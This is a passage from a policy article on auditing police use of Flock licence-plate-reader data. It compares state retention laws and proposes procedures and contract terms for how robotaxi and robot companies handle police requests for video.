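$$\frac{150{,}000}{60 \times 40}\approx 62$$

people working full time. Florence's busiest week would have needed 108. Many towns have fewer police officers than that, so a promise to review every outside search is one that they can't keep.

Most of this work would be duplicated, because a single national search appears in the logs of thousands of towns. If each of Flock's 7,000 police customers reviewed only its own officers' searches, 150,000 searches would come to about 21 per agency. The searching agency also has the case files, so it can check whether the reason given for a search is true.

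An agency has little incentive to look hard for its own misconduct, but an outside auditor could check a random sample of searches. If the auditor examines 5 percent of searches and recognizes every improper one, the chance of catching an officer who made $k$ of them is $1-0.95^k$. That is 5 percent for an officer who made one improper search out of curiosity, 40 percent for one who made ten, and 92 percent for a persistent stalker who made 50.

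Software can review every search. Flock's Audit Assistance tool flags behaviour such as repeated searches for one plate or a burst of activity in the middle of the night. Flock keeps the exact criteria secret so that officers can't learn to avoid them. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project recommended "a healthy dose of skepticism", The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The ACLU observes that the recent arrests don't show whether the tool finds 95 percent of offenders or 5 percent.

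An independent test could show fairly cheaply whether reviewers catch misuse. The auditor would stage 100 searches that imitate known cases of misuse, without telling the reviewers, and count how many led to an inquiry. The auditor should also record what people did after each alert, since flagging a search achieves nothing if the administrator ignores it. The Institute for Justice says that Norfolk's auditors are understaffed.

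### Public reports and penalties

More than 1,500 agencies publish a Flock "transparency portal", Langley wrote, or about a fifth of the company's police customers. The portals show an agency's policy, sharing partners and search activity, but Have I Been Flocked argues that after recent redactions some of the public logs show little more than when each search took place. A resident would learn more from a short annual table showing how many searches had a verified case number, how many used the emergency bypass, how many the software flagged, and what happened to the officers who made the flagged searches.

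Penalties for individuals have become more serious. The Savannah employees lost their jobs, and four of them now face criminal charges, according to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Four Former Savannah Police Department Employees* (2026). Georgia can bring these charges because its law makes misuse of plate reader data a specific crime.

Agencies less often face consequences for sharing data unlawfully. City of Berkeley (2026) lists California's October 2025 lawsuit against El Cajon over sharing data with federal agencies. Punishing police officers also isn't enough when the company controls access. The same source mentions an Illinois Secretary of State audit that found Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data.

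### What state laws require

More than a dozen states have laws on police technologies such as plate readers, but there is no consistent national framework, Iron Mountain Daily News (2026) reports. The limits on routine retention range from minutes to years:

| State | Routine retention | Sharing or use | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire (2016 law) | 3 minutes | Police may not store or transmit ordinary scans | Little public evidence |
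| Maine | 21 days | Police purposes | One system kept data too long |
| Virginia (2025 law) | 21 days | Mostly within Virginia | Reports of agencies breaking the law |
| Washington (2026 law) | 21 days | No use for immigration enforcement | Too new to judge |
| Minnesota (2015 law) | 60 days | Other agencies must meet the same standard | Independent audit every two years |
| Georgia (2018 law) | 30 months | Police purposes | Criminal charges in 2026 |
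| California (2015 law) | No general limit | No sharing outside the state | Lawsuit against El Cajon |

New Hampshire's three-minute limit is the most interesting because it is short enough to leave almost nothing to search afterwards, yet still allows hot-list alerts. In 2014 the state's House rejected a bill with the same limit, and voted 214 to 135 not to consider the matter again that year, according to Vermont Public's *No License Plate Readers In New Hampshire, Lawmakers Rule* (2014). The law that legislators passed two years later also forbids cameras that can photograph the people in a car. It is due to be repealed on 1 January 2027, according to New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*. A bill to keep it, New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to the use of number plate scanning devices* (2026), was introduced this year.

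Washington's new law responds to the kind of sharing that researchers found there in 2025. Besides the 21-day limit, it bans collection near clinics and places of worship, according to a news list kept by activists opposed to Flock. A ban on collection is easier to enforce than a ban on certain searches, because anyone can see whether a camera is outside a clinic.

The Institute for Justice's complaint about Virginia shows that passing a statute doesn't guarantee it will be enforced. Minnesota's law is unusual in providing a way to check compliance. It requires reasonable suspicion and a recorded factual basis for a search, and the state can make a department switch off its readers if an audit finds a pattern of serious violations.

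Software can help enforce the law. Flock says it disabled National Lookup for all agencies in California in March 2025 and blocked new sharing with other states in June, so a Californian department can no longer make that mistake. Such a block works even if officers are careless or dishonest. But EFF asks what would stop Flock from reversing its reforms, and Ring restored police requests after ending them. A legal duty to keep the block in place would be safer than the law or the software alone.

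### One request to a robotaxi company

A robotaxi company could apply most of these controls without waiting for a new law. Take a detective who is investigating a hit-and-run that happened at 8:10 p.m. She asks for all video recorded within half a mile of the crash between 6 p.m. and midnight. A careful company would handle her request like this:

1. Check the sender. An employee logs the request and calls the police department on its published number, because criminals sometimes pose as officers.
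2. Preserve the video. The company stops the relevant clips from being deleted, but doesn't send anything yet.
3. Ask for a warrant. If somebody's life is in danger, a senior lawyer can approve an exception and must record the reason.
4. Narrow the request. The company proposes 20 minutes and a radius of 150 metres.
5. Search by time and place. One employee retrieves the clips and another checks that they match the warrant. Neither uses face recognition or a search in words.
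6. Blur the bystanders. The company hands over the part that shows the crash and keeps a sealed original in case the court or the defence needs it.
7. Close the request. The company deletes the preserved clips once the case no longer needs them, and includes the request in its next public report.

The fourth step does most to protect other people. If the video is spread evenly over the area and the evening, the narrower request covers

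$$\left(\frac{150}{805}\right)^2 \times \frac{20}{360} \approx \frac{1}{500}$$

of what the detective first asked for. It may also find nothing. At the rate estimated earlier, Waymo's cars would pass the average spot about 0.56 times in 20 minutes, so there is roughly a 43 percent chance that at least one did. The detective could then come back and explain why she needs a wider search, for example because a witness saw the car two streets away.

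A company should refuse some requests outright and fight them in court if necessary. These include requests for live access to its cameras, for a police hot list to run on every car, and for a list of everyone filmed outside a clinic or at a protest. The company should also refuse to send a car or robot somewhere to look, because that would turn its machines into police patrols.

The maker of a household robot should refer police to the owner whenever it can, and tell the owner about any warrant unless a court forbids it. It should also blur anyone the warrant doesn't concern, such as a nanny or a guest.

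### When a machine may report on its own

Some emergencies can't wait for a request. A robotaxi that hits someone should call an ambulance, and so should a household robot that finds its owner unconscious. It makes sense to limit automatic reports to a short published list of emergencies, such as serious injuries, fires and immediate threats to life. The machine would send its location and a brief description. Police could ask for the recording later in the usual way.

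A person should check the picture before anyone calls the police about a crime. The caller should also pass on any doubt, for instance that a gun might be a toy, as in the San Mateo case. A household robot could first ask "Are you all right?" and call a relative if there is no answer. It shouldn't look for drugs or listen for arguments, because it would then be informing on the family.

### What a city can require

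Cities have more control over some fleets than others. In California, state agencies license robotaxis, so city councils have little say over their data. Cities often have more control over delivery robots that use their pavements, and the most over machines they buy or hire themselves.

The experience with Flock suggests several terms for a permit or contract. The retention limit should cover search indexes and backups as well as video. The agreement should override the company's standard terms, since Stanley (2025) found in *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* that Flock's default contract gave the company a license to share data. The agreement should also list what each log entry must contain, so that the company can't remove officers' names a year later. The city should have to approve any new search feature before it reaches the machines.

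The city should be able to have the cameras physically covered or removed when the agreement ends. The City of Berkeley reports that Eugene, Oregon, ordered a camera shut down and later learned from a resident that Flock had switched it back on. The contract should also set a fixed payment for each violation, because a city may tolerate many small breaches before taking a step as drastic as ending the contract.

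### What an outside auditor could check

The auditor can start with paper records. Comparing active accounts with the current staff list would have exposed the former sheriff's employee in Georgia. The auditor can also match a sample of disclosures with the warrants behind them. Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs* notes that Flock also keeps an event log of changes to hot lists, users and sharing. A robot company should keep one too, because it would show, for example, that someone had given an outside agency access for two days and then removed it.

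The auditor should also test the system directly. To check retention, an assistant with a bright purple umbrella could stand where a delivery robot will pass. The day after the retention limit expires, the auditor searches the video, the index and the backups for the umbrella. If it turns up in any of them, the company has kept data too long. If it doesn't, the auditor must confirm that the same search would have found it a day after the robot passed.

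Each of these test searches should appear in the audit log with the right time, user and reason. The auditor can also compare the fingerprint of the software on a few randomly chosen machines with that of the version the company submitted for inspection. These checks would not catch an employee who photographs a screen with a phone, so the company would still have to limit how many people can open the recordings.
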